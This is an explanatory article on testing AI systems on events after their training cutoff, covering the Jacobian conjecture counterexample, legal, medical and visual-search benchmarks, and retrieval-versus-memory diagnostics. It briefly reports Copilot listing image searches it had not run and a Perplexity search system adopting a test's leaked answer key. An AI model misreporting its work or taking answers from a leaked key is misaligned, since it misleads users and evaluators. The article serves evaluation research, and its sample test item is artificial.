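Older pages about a scientific question can be plentiful, easy to find and out of date. The Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, became an example in July 2026. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which are rules that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space near each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, different inputs close to that point have different outputs, so the map can be reversed locally.

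The conjecture, which the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed in 1939, is that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the whole map. This is easy to prove with one variable, because the map must have the form *ax* + *b*, which can be reversed by subtracting *b* and dividing by *a*. With more variables, two distant inputs might have the same output even though no two nearby inputs do. Similarly, each step up a spiral ramp takes a walker to a new spot as seen from above, but a full turn leads back to the old one.

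Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the AI model Claude Fable 5 to find a map with this property. He announced it in a casual post on X, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The map turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into three new numbers:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

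The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all have the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. Readers can check this by hand. For the second input, *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* are both −1/2. The first number of the output is then −13/16 + 9/16, or −1/4. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) calls the verification extremely quick. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked the example with Isabelle, a program that verifies every step of a proof.

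The conjecture is therefore false in three dimensions. It is also false in every higher dimension, because one can add variables and leave them unchanged. Shuhong Gao writes in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026, last revised on 4 November) that the two-dimensional case "remains open".

A model with a training cutoff in April or May 2026 learned only that the Jacobian conjecture was an open problem. A Claude model helped find the counterexample, but the discovery did not change Claude's parameters. The blog post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports that, days after the announcement, its writer asked Claude what most mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied that "no counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture has been found" and asked whether the writer had a source. The post doesn't mention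 which version of Claude this was or whether it could search.

Search alone does not guarantee the right answer. Older pages about the Jacobian conjecture are easy to find because it was well known long before 2026. The mathematician Stephen Smale put it on his 1998 list of 18 problems for the next century, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Even a page written after the discovery may contain the old answer. The abstract of an August preprint by Pissolato (2026), *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture*, gives the correct status for each dimension, but the introduction still calls the conjecture "a famous open problem". A system that reads only the introduction would get an outdated answer from a recent source.

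A search might also turn up supposed proofs of the two-dimensional case of the Jacobian conjecture. Kuo, Parusinski and Paunescu (2005) announced one in *A Proof of the Plane Jacobian Conjecture* and withdrew the paper within four months. In another preprint, *Proof of Two Dimensional Jacobian Conjecture*, Su rejects other mathematicians' criticism that the argument has gaps. A system that relies on either title would report that the two-dimensional case is settled.

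A tester could turn all this into the following item:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | As of 4 November 2026, in which dimensions was the Jacobian conjecture over the complex numbers known to be true, known to be false, or still open? |
| Outdated answer | It is true in one dimension and open in all others. Nobody has found a counterexample. |
| Correct answer | It is true in one dimension, open in two, and false in three or more. |
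| Grading note | Require the correct status for all three ranges. "It is false" is incomplete, and "it is open" is wrong unless the reply limits this to two dimensions. Do not accept a withdrawn or disputed preprint as proof of the two-dimensional case. Do not require Alpöge's name or the date. |

The fixed date matters because someone may later settle the two-dimensional case. The required answer omits the announcement date because Shuhong Gao gives it as 19 July, while Ramos and colleagues give 20 July. A simpler question, "Has anyone disproved the Jacobian conjecture?", would be easier to grade but much easier to guess.

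### Writing questions from new papers

Researchers can build tests from new papers much as they do from news, by choosing a dated finding and checking that older papers don't contain it. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) summarises two tests that use scientific literature. One of them, FreshBench, combines dated preprints with news articles and Wikipedia edits to track a model's performance over time. Its developers found that newer models were more capable overall but often declined faster on material from after their release.

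The other test, MedChangeQA, consists of medical questions whose accepted answers changed as new evidence appeared. Its developers tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all since replaced by newer ones. Accuracy fell sharply when a question required the up-to-date answer, and the models often gave the old one. The developers attribute this to the large amount of older medical literature in the training data. The Jacobian conjecture presents the same difficulty, but an outdated medical answer could harm a patient who relies on it.

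A paper's contents can be harder to turn into a question than a council vote. Shuhong Gao's abstract lists two new counterexamples in four dimensions and two in five, but the body of the paper shows that one of the five-dimensional maps is a four-dimensional map with an extra variable that stays the same. So the answer to "How many four-dimensional counterexamples does the paper contain?" could be two or three. Whether three is correct may also depend on the version, since Gao links this part of the work to the later revision in a note on the use of AI, so a question writer should name the version as well as the paper.

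New papers also contain small mistakes that a question writer can copy into the reference answer. Pissolato gives the third part of Alpöge's map a degree of 5, but its highest term, *x*³*z*, has degree 4. Tao writes that 1,299 terms in the determinant have to cancel, but the formula beside that figure gives 1,329. These mistakes don't affect the mathematics that follows, but a system that calculated either number correctly would lose marks against a reference answer taken from the text.

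For some results, a tester can avoid this by checking the reply directly. The tester could ask for two inputs, other than the three published ones, that Alpöge's map sends to the same output. A typical output has exactly three inputs, so there are infinitely many correct answers, and a short program can check any of them. But the model then has to do some algebra as well as find the map, so a wrong answer could come from failing at either.

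### When the law changes

Legal questions combine the two difficulties because the rules are specific to one place and pages with the old wording remain online after an amendment. A lawyer may need either version, since a court normally applies the law that was in force when the events took place. Prior and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich built a test of 312 questions about six German statutes to see whether models choose the right version.

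For 115 of the questions, the correct answer depends on an amendment made after the cutoff of 1 November 2024. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. Until the end of 2024 the objection needed a handwritten signature, but since January 2025 an email has been enough. The other 197 questions require an older version of the law. One concerns a police officer who orders a blood test for a driver in March 2017 without asking an available judge. This was unlawful then, but an amendment that August made such orders lawful.

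Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the questions from pairs of old and new provisions, and legal experts accepted only 312 of 697. They rejected some because the amendment had changed only the wording, and others because both versions of the law led to the same result. A model could have answered either kind correctly using the wrong version of the law.

On the questions about new amendments, GPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion 40% of the time without search and 47% with it. Claude Sonnet 3.7's score rose from 24% to 63% with search. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so GPT-5.1 without search did worse than chance on those. A model that applies the old law would be expected to do this badly, because the question writers chose cases in which the old law gives the wrong result. Without search, neither model's legal reasoning earned full marks on any question.

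Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 of the 115 questions, and GPT-5.1 declined none. These figures are hard to interpret because the models were instructed to rely only on the legal texts provided and to decline if these were insufficient. In the test without search, the researchers provided no texts, so a model that followed the instructions literally would have declined every question.

Prior and colleagues got much better results by replacing the web with a collection of dated statutes. Their software took the date of the events from the question, removed every version of the law that wasn't in force on that date, and gave the model the most relevant provisions that remained. Both models then reached the right conclusion on at least 83% of the questions about new amendments.

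Search was less reliable when a question required an older law. On questions about a single older provision, GPT-5.2 reached the right conclusion 50% of the time without search, 47% with search and 73% with the dated statutes. Across all the questions about older law, models using search scored about 0.20 to 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, on cases after 30 October 2014, the midpoint of the dates in the test, than on earlier cases. The other methods showed no significant difference. The later cases go back as far as 2014, so they are not necessarily newer than a model's training cutoff. Prior and colleagues think search engines favour current pages, which helps with a new amendment but can give a model the wrong law for an old case.

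## Questions about recent images

A question about a council vote or a statute includes the name of its subject, which a system can type into a search engine. When a question about a photograph refers only to "this building" or "the woman on the left", the system first has to identify what the picture shows and then find out what happened. It can fail at either step.

Reddy, Rui and colleagues (2021) built an early test of both steps, *MuMuQA*, from 1,384 questions about Voice of America news articles. One picture shows two politicians, and the question is about the party of "the person with the blue tie". The caption identifies him as Benjamin Netanyahu, and the article gives his party, Likud. Systems received the caption and the article with each question, so they never had to run a search or recognise a face. Later tests usually provide only the picture.

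### One photograph and three ways to the answer

On 30 October 2024, Alberto Saiz photographed people walking through flooded streets in Valencia, Spain, for the Associated Press. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes how Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism later gave the picture to several chatbots and asked where, when and by whom it was taken.

A model without search can use only the visible clues and what it learned in training. A number plate with a blue European Union band and stucco walls with stone trim suggest southern Europe, and the muddy water suggests a flood. The model may name the city if its training data cover the Valencia flood. It can only guess the photographer, because nothing in the scene identifies him.

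A system with text search can turn those clues into queries. Perplexity Pro Search identified the flood and the date this way, then looked for photographers who had covered it and found Saiz. Grok noticed many of the same details but gave too much weight to a shirt printed with "Venice Beach" and answered that the picture showed floods in Venice, Italy. After that mistake, even a perfect search for photographers of the Venice floods would not have found Saiz.

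A reverse image search needs no description, because the search engine reduces the picture to a digital fingerprint of its colours, shapes and textures and looks for matches in its database. For the Valencia photograph, Google's tool returned news articles that had published it, many with Saiz's name beside it. A match like this settles the place, date and photographer together, but only if the picture is already on a page that the search engine has indexed, so the method won't help with a photograph that a resident took this morning.

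The Tow Center tested seven chatbots on ten press photographs. Only 14 of 280 answers gave the correct place, date and photographer. GPT-5 did best, with just over a quarter of its answers correct, partly because it sometimes seemed to run a reverse image search. Most of the chatbots recognised the Vatican in a May 2025 picture of Pope Leo XIV but mistook him for a predecessor, so they gave the wrong date and photographer. Copilot credited a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar to "John Smith" in Moscow and listed several image searches that it had not run.

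### LiveVQA

*Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents LiveVQA, a dataset of 28,488 images and 107,143 questions about them. GPT-4.1 helped produce the questions. The material dates from April 2024 to early May 2025 and comes from news sites such as the BBC and CNN (7,579 images), YouTube videos of up to ten minutes (11,948) and scientific papers (8,961).

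Level 1 questions ask the system to identify a person, place, organisation, event or object. For a diagram from a paper, they ask for the paper's title or first author. Level 2 questions require a further step, such as finding out when an event took place, why it happened or how many people it involved.

GPT-4.1 discarded news pictures with only a weak link to the event, such as a close-up of a pen. Software removed icons, small images and near-duplicates. It also extracted still frames from the videos and cropped out on-screen text. The researchers kept one or two distinctive diagrams from each paper and avoided ordinary charts. GPT-4.1 then filtered the questions. At Level 1, it removed 26.7% of the samples, including questions with answers as vague as "city". At Level 2, it removed the 13% it could not answer correctly even with the accompanying text. Four of the researchers checked samples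 from each stage and approved 93–99% of them.

The test uses 1,500 of the images, with one question at each level. A person had to be able to find each answer within ten minutes, using a browser and reverse image search. The researchers also dropped questions that two of four leading models could already answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the news images. Some of the published averages across news, videos and papers do not match the separate scores, so the table leaves them out.

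| Model | Search | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 27.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | Text | 25.0 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | MMSearch, which can search with the image | 42.0 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 28.0 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 17.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | None | 26.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Text | 24.6 | 2.0 |
| o3 | Its own image search | 33.6 | 14.6 |

Newer models have replaced all of these. Text search made every model slightly or substantially worse, probably because a text query helps little until the system has identified what the image shows. Searching with the image raised GPT-4.1's Level 2 score more than fivefold.

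The Level 1 scores without search look high for material that was supposed to be new, probably mainly because a new photograph can show a familiar thing, such as a well-known company's headquarters. Without search, GPT-4.1 identified 50.7% of the organisations in the news pictures but only 15.2% of the events. On diagrams from papers, where familiarity helps much less, no model without search exceeded 1% at Level 1, while GPT-4.1 with MMSearch reached 36.1%. Some of the material wasn't new, since GPT-4.1's cutoff was June 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was January 2025. But Fu and colleagues had great difficulty collecting news and videos more than two months old, so most of those images probably date from 2025.

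Fu and colleagues also trained two small models, the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, on the LiveVQA questions by adjusting a small set of added parameters. They then tested the models on reworded multiple-choice versions of questions from the training set. Accuracy on these rose, and training on multiple-choice questions with short answers worked best. When the training answers included written reasoning, the gains stopped almost immediately. The results show that the models could recall facts they had just been trained on, but not that they would recognise the same people or places in different photographs.

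As a side effect, scores on MMMU, a test of subject knowledge with images, improved by 4.2%. Scores on MMStar, which Fu and colleagues used to measure visual perception, fell with every format, including a drop from 65.80% to 58.16% with the simple-answer format. Fu and colleagues see an inherent conflict between adding visual knowledge and preserving perception, but they tested only two small models from one family and left most of the parameters unchanged, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

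### Later tests of visual search

For *MMSearch-Plus*, Tao, Teng and colleagues (2025) looked for events that were new or that few people had recorded. Their 311 tasks use frames from online videos and figures from papers, chosen so that Google's image search would not find them directly. A typical task shows part of a sports match and asks about something outside the frame, such as who scored next. Skilled human testers with a browser and up to 20 minutes per task answered 22.8% correctly.

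*VisBrowse-Bench* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 169 questions that each require at least three steps and two pieces of visual evidence. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in both tests. The last column shows the results when models could also search for images and examine part of a picture or search with it.

| Test | Model | No search | Text search | Text and image tools |
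|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMSearch-Plus | o3 | 15.1 | 37.0 | 37.6 |
| MMSearch-Plus | GPT-5 | 10.3 | not reported | 35.4 |
| MMSearch-Plus | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.6 | not reported | 27.7 |
| VisBrowse-Bench | GPT-5.2 | 14.8 | 26.0 | 28.4 |
| VisBrowse-Bench | Gemini 3 Flash | 32.5 | 37.9 | 39.1 |
| VisBrowse-Bench | Gemini 3 Pro | 23.7 | 38.5 | 40.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on VisBrowse-Bench, 47.6%. VisBrowse-Bench did not select its pictures by date, and Gemini 3 Flash answered more of the questions from memory than GPT-5.2 did with every tool. The test is therefore better evidence of how well models combine text and images than of how well they handle new events.

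Text search helped o3 on MMSearch-Plus much more than it helped any model on LiveVQA. Tao and colleagues let o3 write three to five queries at a time for up to 20 rounds, so it could turn a half-legible sign into a query and refine it. Adding image tools to text search improved results very little, partly because of how the researchers chose the pictures and partly because o3 sometimes didn't use the tools. On 23 of the easier questions, o3 was right when it received image-search results automatically and wrong when it had to decide what to search for. In nine of the ten such cases the researchers examined, o3 had never run an image search.

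Visual tests also go out of date. Tao and colleagues found that newer models could answer some of their questions without search because the models recognised people or things that earlier ones did not. The researchers plan to refresh the test regularly. *ToolSmith* (2026), published in November, still used LiveVQA. The events in LiveVQA's original questions happened about a year or more before GPT-6 Astra's training cutoff.

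### Captions, visible text and faces

Text in an image can give away the answer. A news channel's banner may name the event, for example, so Fu and colleagues cropped text out of their video frames. Image search can also make the task too easy. *Vision-DeepResearch Benchmark* (2026) points out that searching with a whole image often returns a near-identical copy with identifying information attached, so the system only has to read the caption. Asking about a small object in a crowded scene makes this shortcut less useful.

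Sometimes a model can answer a question about a picture from the question's wording alone. To check, a tester can remove the picture and ask again. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes using this check on five models with 4,751 questions. With most replies limited to 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, GPT-5.5 returned a blank reply to 78.9% of the questions without the picture and to 38.4% with it. A tester who counted only correct answers might mistake these blank replies for evidence that the questions depended on the picture.

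When asked who is in a picture, a model may recognise the person but decline to say. On LiveVQA's news pictures, GPT-4.1 without search named the right person 6.3% of the time, compared with 46.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 probably scored low because OpenAI trained its models not to identify people from their faces, although Fu and colleagues don't discuss this. With MMSearch, which could find pages that named the person, GPT-4.1 reached 35.8%.

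Questions about people affect the overall ranking. The published percentages imply that about 110 of the 500 Level 1 news questions ask the model to identify a person. On the other 390 or so, GPT-4.1 was right about 33% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 23%, yet Gemini has the slightly higher overall score. Someone choosing a model to identify buildings would draw the wrong conclusion from the overall score.

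Counting refusals separately helps, but the grader's instructions need to distinguish declining to answer from not knowing the answer. In *MultiPriv* (2025), a test of how models handle private information, a judge model marks a reply as a refusal if the tested model cites privacy or states that it cannot answer. "I don't identify people from photographs" and "I can't tell who this is" would therefore both count as refusals. Tao and colleagues avoided much of this problem by masking faces and asking about other details.

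A model can also name a person without recognizing them. In an experiment in *Contrastive Privacy* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro identified two people in a deliberately obscured photograph as Nigel Farage and Tucker Carlson, but one of them was Leonardo DiCaprio. The model gave different names when the researchers repeated the question, so asking several times is an easy way to expose such guessing.

### Old pictures and AI-generated ones

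People often share an old photograph or video as if it showed a current event. The question "Is this the fire in Tel Aviv?" then has a false premise, and a system has to find an earlier copy of the image or video to correct it. Reverse image search can do this, but it may also return recent posts that repeat the false caption. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, reported in *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) that Google's AI summaries of image searches had misinformed users about widely shared videos.

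In February 2026, Full Fact began asking chatbots about the claims it was investigating, just before it published each fact check and again afterwards. Its reporters worded each question neutrally. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4, and recorded 39 major errors in the first five months, most of which involved pictures or videos. The August report does not give the total number of questions, so readers cannot calculate an error rate.

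Several errors concerned old footage. Grok said a video of a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia showed Tel Aviv during Iran's missile attacks. ChatGPT claimed that a clip of a fire in Glasgow matched footage an Israeli news outlet had posted on 26 October 2024, and named a street in Tel Aviv as the location. All three Gemini models and ChatGPT mistook a London march in September 2025 for one by the same movement in May 2026. Footage of repeated events is particularly hard to date because the flags and slogans may be the same each time.

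With AI-generated pictures, no original event exists to find. The table shows some of the fakes that chatbots accepted as real.

| Fake picture | Chatbots that called it real | After the fact check |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged window on a Ryanair flight | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Pro | All three corrected themselves |
| Earth seen from the Artemis II mission | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok corrected itself; both Gemini models repeated the error |
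| Human chain around an Iranian power plant | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok repeated the error |
| Jewish charity ambulances on fire in London | Grok | Grok corrected itself |
| Funeral of Iranian children | Grok, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not reported |

The corrections often cited Full Fact's own articles. A chatbot that corrects itself by finding such an article may be no better at spotting the next fake before anyone has written about it. A chatbot may also fail to recognise images made with its own company's generator. According to an AFP report carried by RNZ (2025), Gemini identified a picture of a protest as genuine although someone had made it with Gemini.

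A test needs real pictures as well as fakes, because a model that called every picture fake would get full marks on a test containing only fakes. All the chatbots in the Tow Center's test labelled at least one real press photograph as AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six of the ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the same mistake about real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates and repeated it after Full Fact had published the correct explanation.

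OpenAI and Google objected to Full Fact's method. OpenAI noted that the questions contained links to social media posts, not the image files. This is a serious weakness if a chatbot couldn't open the link. When asked about an AI-generated picture of a political rally in Wigan, ChatGPT described it as a car boot sale and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the back of a bus, which suggests the models may not have received the image. A tester should attach the file and first ask the model to describe it.

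Both companies also pointed out that Full Fact had used developer access, which differs from the ordinary apps. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retried them. But Google did this after Full Fact had contacted it, when many of the fact checks were already online, so we can't tell from its results how the website would have answered on the day the picture appeared.

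## Telling retrieval apart from memory and guessing

A system that correctly answers a question about last week's news may have found the answer on a web page, remembered it, worked it out from older knowledge or guessed. The replies can look identical, so testers try to tell these cases apart by asking the same questions under different conditions and seeing which answers change.

### The same questions with and without search

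The basic control is to run a test twice, once with search and once closed-book. Zhang and colleagues did this with the 200 human-reviewed questions in LiveNewsBench. With search, each model could make up to five queries and open up to five pages. The table gives percentages. Newer models have replaced all of those listed.

| Model | With search | Closed-book | Gain | Share of missed questions recovered |
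|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 84.5 | 10.0 | 74.5 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.0 | 13.0 | 69.0 | 79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.0 | 21.5 | 52.5 | 67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.5 | 20.5 | 40.0 | 50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.5 | 3.5 | 46.0 | 48 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.0 | 10.0 | 17.0 | 19 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 26 of 200 questions correctly closed-book and 164 with search, a gain of 69 percentage points. If it still got all 26 right with search, it also answered 138 of the 174 it had missed, or about 79%. This is the minimum, because if a misleading page made it lose any of the 26, it must have recovered more than 138 to reach 164. If it lost all 26, it recovered 164 of the 174, or 94%. Publishing each question's result in both conditions would give the exact number.

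The recovered share is a fairer measure than the gain when models start from different levels of knowledge. Qwen3 8B, a small model, gained more points than Gemini 3 Pro, but only because it had more to gain. Gemini recovered a slightly larger share.

Both measures describe the model and its search software together, so the 69-point gain applies only to one particular set-up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 40.0% with Anthropic's own search service in place of the researchers' software, while GPT-5.2 rose to 90.0% with OpenAI's. Zhang and colleagues could only speculate about the reasons, because neither company discloses enough about how its service works. Allowing more queries can also lower the score. When the researchers raised the limit from five to seven, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 82.0% to 67.0%, which is probably too large a drop on the same 200 questions to be chance.

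### Recent questions that models can still answer

A closed-book run also shows whether a test requires search. Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.3% on FreshQA closed-book but only 20.5% on LiveNewsBench. Even on the 154 FreshQA questions with fast-changing answers, it scored 46.8%, probably because some of the current answers were already in its training data.

The events in LiveNewsBench are much newer, yet Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 still got about a fifth of the questions right. Zhang and colleagues read the correct closed-book replies of leading models and found that some were inferences. One question was which US agency had carried out a strike on a Venezuelan dock allegedly used to load drug-smuggling boats. Many models correctly answered the CIA, which has a long history of covert operations abroad. Only a few agencies are plausible, so a well-informed person who had missed the news might have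 said the same.

Systems can make the same inferences when they have search. If a system finds nothing about the dock and answers "the CIA" anyway, its score with search includes a lucky guess. Comparing scores with and without search removes much of this effect, since the same guess is usually marked correct in both.

### Correcting for guesses

In a multiple-choice test, a tester can estimate how many correct answers came from guessing. Suppose a model answers 57 of 100 five-option questions correctly. Random guesses are wrong four times out of five, so the 43 wrong answers suggest about 54 guesses, of which about 11 were right. Subtracting these leaves about 46 questions that the model knew or could infer. In general, if *c* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of options, the estimated share known or inferred is

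(*c* − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*).

Here that is (0.57 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 46.25%.

The formula assumes that the model answers every question and picks evenly among all the options when it doesn't know. If the model can rule out two of the five options as absurd, a guess succeeds a third of the time, and the same 57% score means it knew or inferred only about 35% of the answers. Weak wrong options make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. An outdated answer among the options makes it look less knowledgeable, because it attracts guesses and they succeed less often than chance.

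Questions without answer choices have no fixed guessing rate. Asking the same question several times can expose guessing if the model names a different person each time, but not if it infers "the CIA" every time. Repeated tries can also inflate a score, because some tests count a question as answered if any try is correct. With four tries, this measure is called pass@4. A model with a one-in-eight chance of guessing right on each try would pass about 41% of the questions under pass@4.

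### Three diagnostics on older questions

*LiveBrowseComp* uses pass@4 to test whether models use the web to find answers or only to check answers they already have. It describes three experiments on older tests before presenting its new questions.

In one test, the developers took away all the tools, and MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of BrowseComp, the static benchmark of hard web searches. Its score rose by 28.5 points when it had tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered only 20.4% without tools but gained 49.4 points with them. The scores without tools are closer to an upper limit than to what a user would see, because the models had four tries and were told to "make your best educated guess" when uncertain.

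Another experiment used BrowseComp-Plus, whose frozen collection has labels showing which documents support each answer. Those documents were deleted, leaving the irrelevant ones and the ones that only look relevant. The models could still search, but nothing they found would confirm the right answer. The average for six models fell to 6.2%, from 26.1% closed-book, though they might have been expected to match their closed-book scores by falling back on what they knew. Kimi-K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%, and MiniMax M2.5 scored 8.0%, less than a fifth of its closed-book result.

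The developers also traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than a retrieved page. In the Alder Creek mayor example, a system that searches for "Dana Whitlock elected mayor" before any page has named her is checking a guess, while one that searches for "Alder Creek special election results" and then reads her name has discovered the answer. After retrieving a supporting document, models used its evidence within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

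The developers call this pattern intrinsic knowledge dependence. In their view, models propose answers from memory and use search mainly to confirm them, so their search breaks down when they find no confirmation.

The result of the experiment with missing documents may have a simpler explanation. Models had to commit to a best guess under the closed-book instructions, but avoid "unsupported speculation" under the default search instructions. A model that searched, found no support and declined to answer was following its instructions, but it scored zero. The remaining misleading documents may also have led some models to replace a correct guess with a wrong one. The published comparison counts only correct answers, so it can't separate these cases. A cleaner experiment would give the same instructions in both conditions, count abstentions separately and add a third condition in which every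 search returns nothing.

The query result is also ambiguous, because a sensible person given clues as vague as BrowseComp's would think of candidates and look them up too. Without the same measurement for people, it is hard to judge whether half is a lot.

### Results on new questions

No model reached 2% closed-book on LiveBrowseComp's questions. With search, the eleven models' average scores over four tries ranged from 28.0% to 43.2%. The table compares these scores with the same models' averages on BrowseComp.

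| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
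| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |

To check that the new questions weren't simply harder, the developers had a separate group of people attempt questions from both tests. These people spent at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time.

The rankings changed as well. DeepSeek V3.2 rose from last place to sixth, and GLM 5.1 fell from fourth to seventh. *LiveBrowseComp* reports a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two tests, where 1 means an identical order, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. Most of the disagreement comes from DeepSeek V3.2. The scores in the table give a correlation of about 0.77 for all eleven models and about 0.92 without it.

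### Does memory explain the drop?

The developers argue that since people find the two tests equally hard, the models' lower scores must reflect the loss of help from memory. The human results are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because people failed about 70% of the questions on both tests, while the models solved 51–77% of BrowseComp. Many of the questions behind the gap in the models' scores are therefore ones that people couldn't solve, and people's matching solve rates don't show whether those questions are equally hard on both tests.

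Remembered answers also have difficulty explaining the full size of the drop. GLM 5.1 answered 23.3% of BrowseComp-Plus questions closed-book, even with four tries and encouragement to guess, but lost 34.1 points on the new questions. If it had lost only the answers it remembered, the drop should have been at least 10 points smaller. MiniMax M2.5 had more than twice Kimi-K2.5's closed-book score on the same questions (44.5% against 19.7%), yet the two lost nearly the same amount. Partial knowledge may account for some of the rest, since a model that recognises one clue has less to find.

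Later results suggest even more strongly that memory is only part of the explanation. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp closed-book, but that models built on the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averaged only 1.5%. Their search model, Glasseeker-9B, was built on an even smaller Qwen3.5 model, so it probably knew very few of the answers. Its score still fell from 61.6% on BrowseComp to 31.3% on LiveBrowseComp. They had also blocked known sources of leaked answers, so leaks are unlikely to explain the difference.

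The new questions may be harder for models to answer by searching, even if they aren't harder for people. Recent, obscure facts appear on fewer pages, and a search engine may not have indexed them well. LiveBrowseComp relied on a single search service. It also did not let models condense their earlier work when their context window filled up, which probably lowers scores more on the new questions because they take more steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 48.1% on LiveBrowseComp with Pang and colleagues' software, almost 10 points more than in the original evaluation. But when they ran GLM-5.2 on both tests with that software, its score still dropped from 66.0% on the older questions to 41.1% on the new ones.

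The near-zero closed-book scores are good evidence that LiveBrowseComp measures something other than stored answers, but they don't show that memory explains the whole gap between the old and new tests.

### What logs and citations can show

A search log records a system's queries, the results it received and the pages it opened. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), which averaged 100 runs per model, GPT-6.1-Sol made 9.5 searches and opened pages 13.4 times per run, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 22.0 searches and opened pages 14.2 times. These counts show that the models searched and opened pages, but a model can search many times and still answer from memory.

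The order of events is better evidence. If a name or figure first appears in a retrieved page and then in the model's reasoning, the model probably got it from that page. If it appears in the first query, the model already had it before retrieving anything. The best test is to remove the page and run the question again, although the system may then find the same fact elsewhere.

A citation is weaker evidence than a log, because a system can write an answer from memory and attach a page found afterwards. It may not even have opened the page. In LiveNewsBench, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.4 searches but only 0.6 page visits per question, so it relied heavily on the short extracts that search engines display. Testers often have only citations, though. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial research systems provide a summary and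 a list of web addresses, but not the full log.

Some testers use logs to filter their questions. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) describes discarding questions that agents, given three tries, answered correctly without searching. This removes some questions that models can answer from memory but, unlike a closed-book run, misses those where a model knows the answer and searches anyway.

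### When a system finds the test's own answers

Many tests are available online with their answers, so a system may retrieve the answer key instead of the evidence it was supposed to find. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found the 3% leak in Humanity's Last Exam by logging three search systems from Perplexity. One system had calculated its own answer, then found a copy of the test on Hugging Face and adopted the published answer instead.

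To check whether the affected questions were just easy, Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. That lowers the score on the whole test by at most about half a percentage point, which matters only when leading systems are nearly tied. Other sites may also contain the answers. Limiting the search to pages from before the test's release also lowered the scores, but some of the later pages may have contained legitimate information, and some pages lack the publication dates that the filter depends on.

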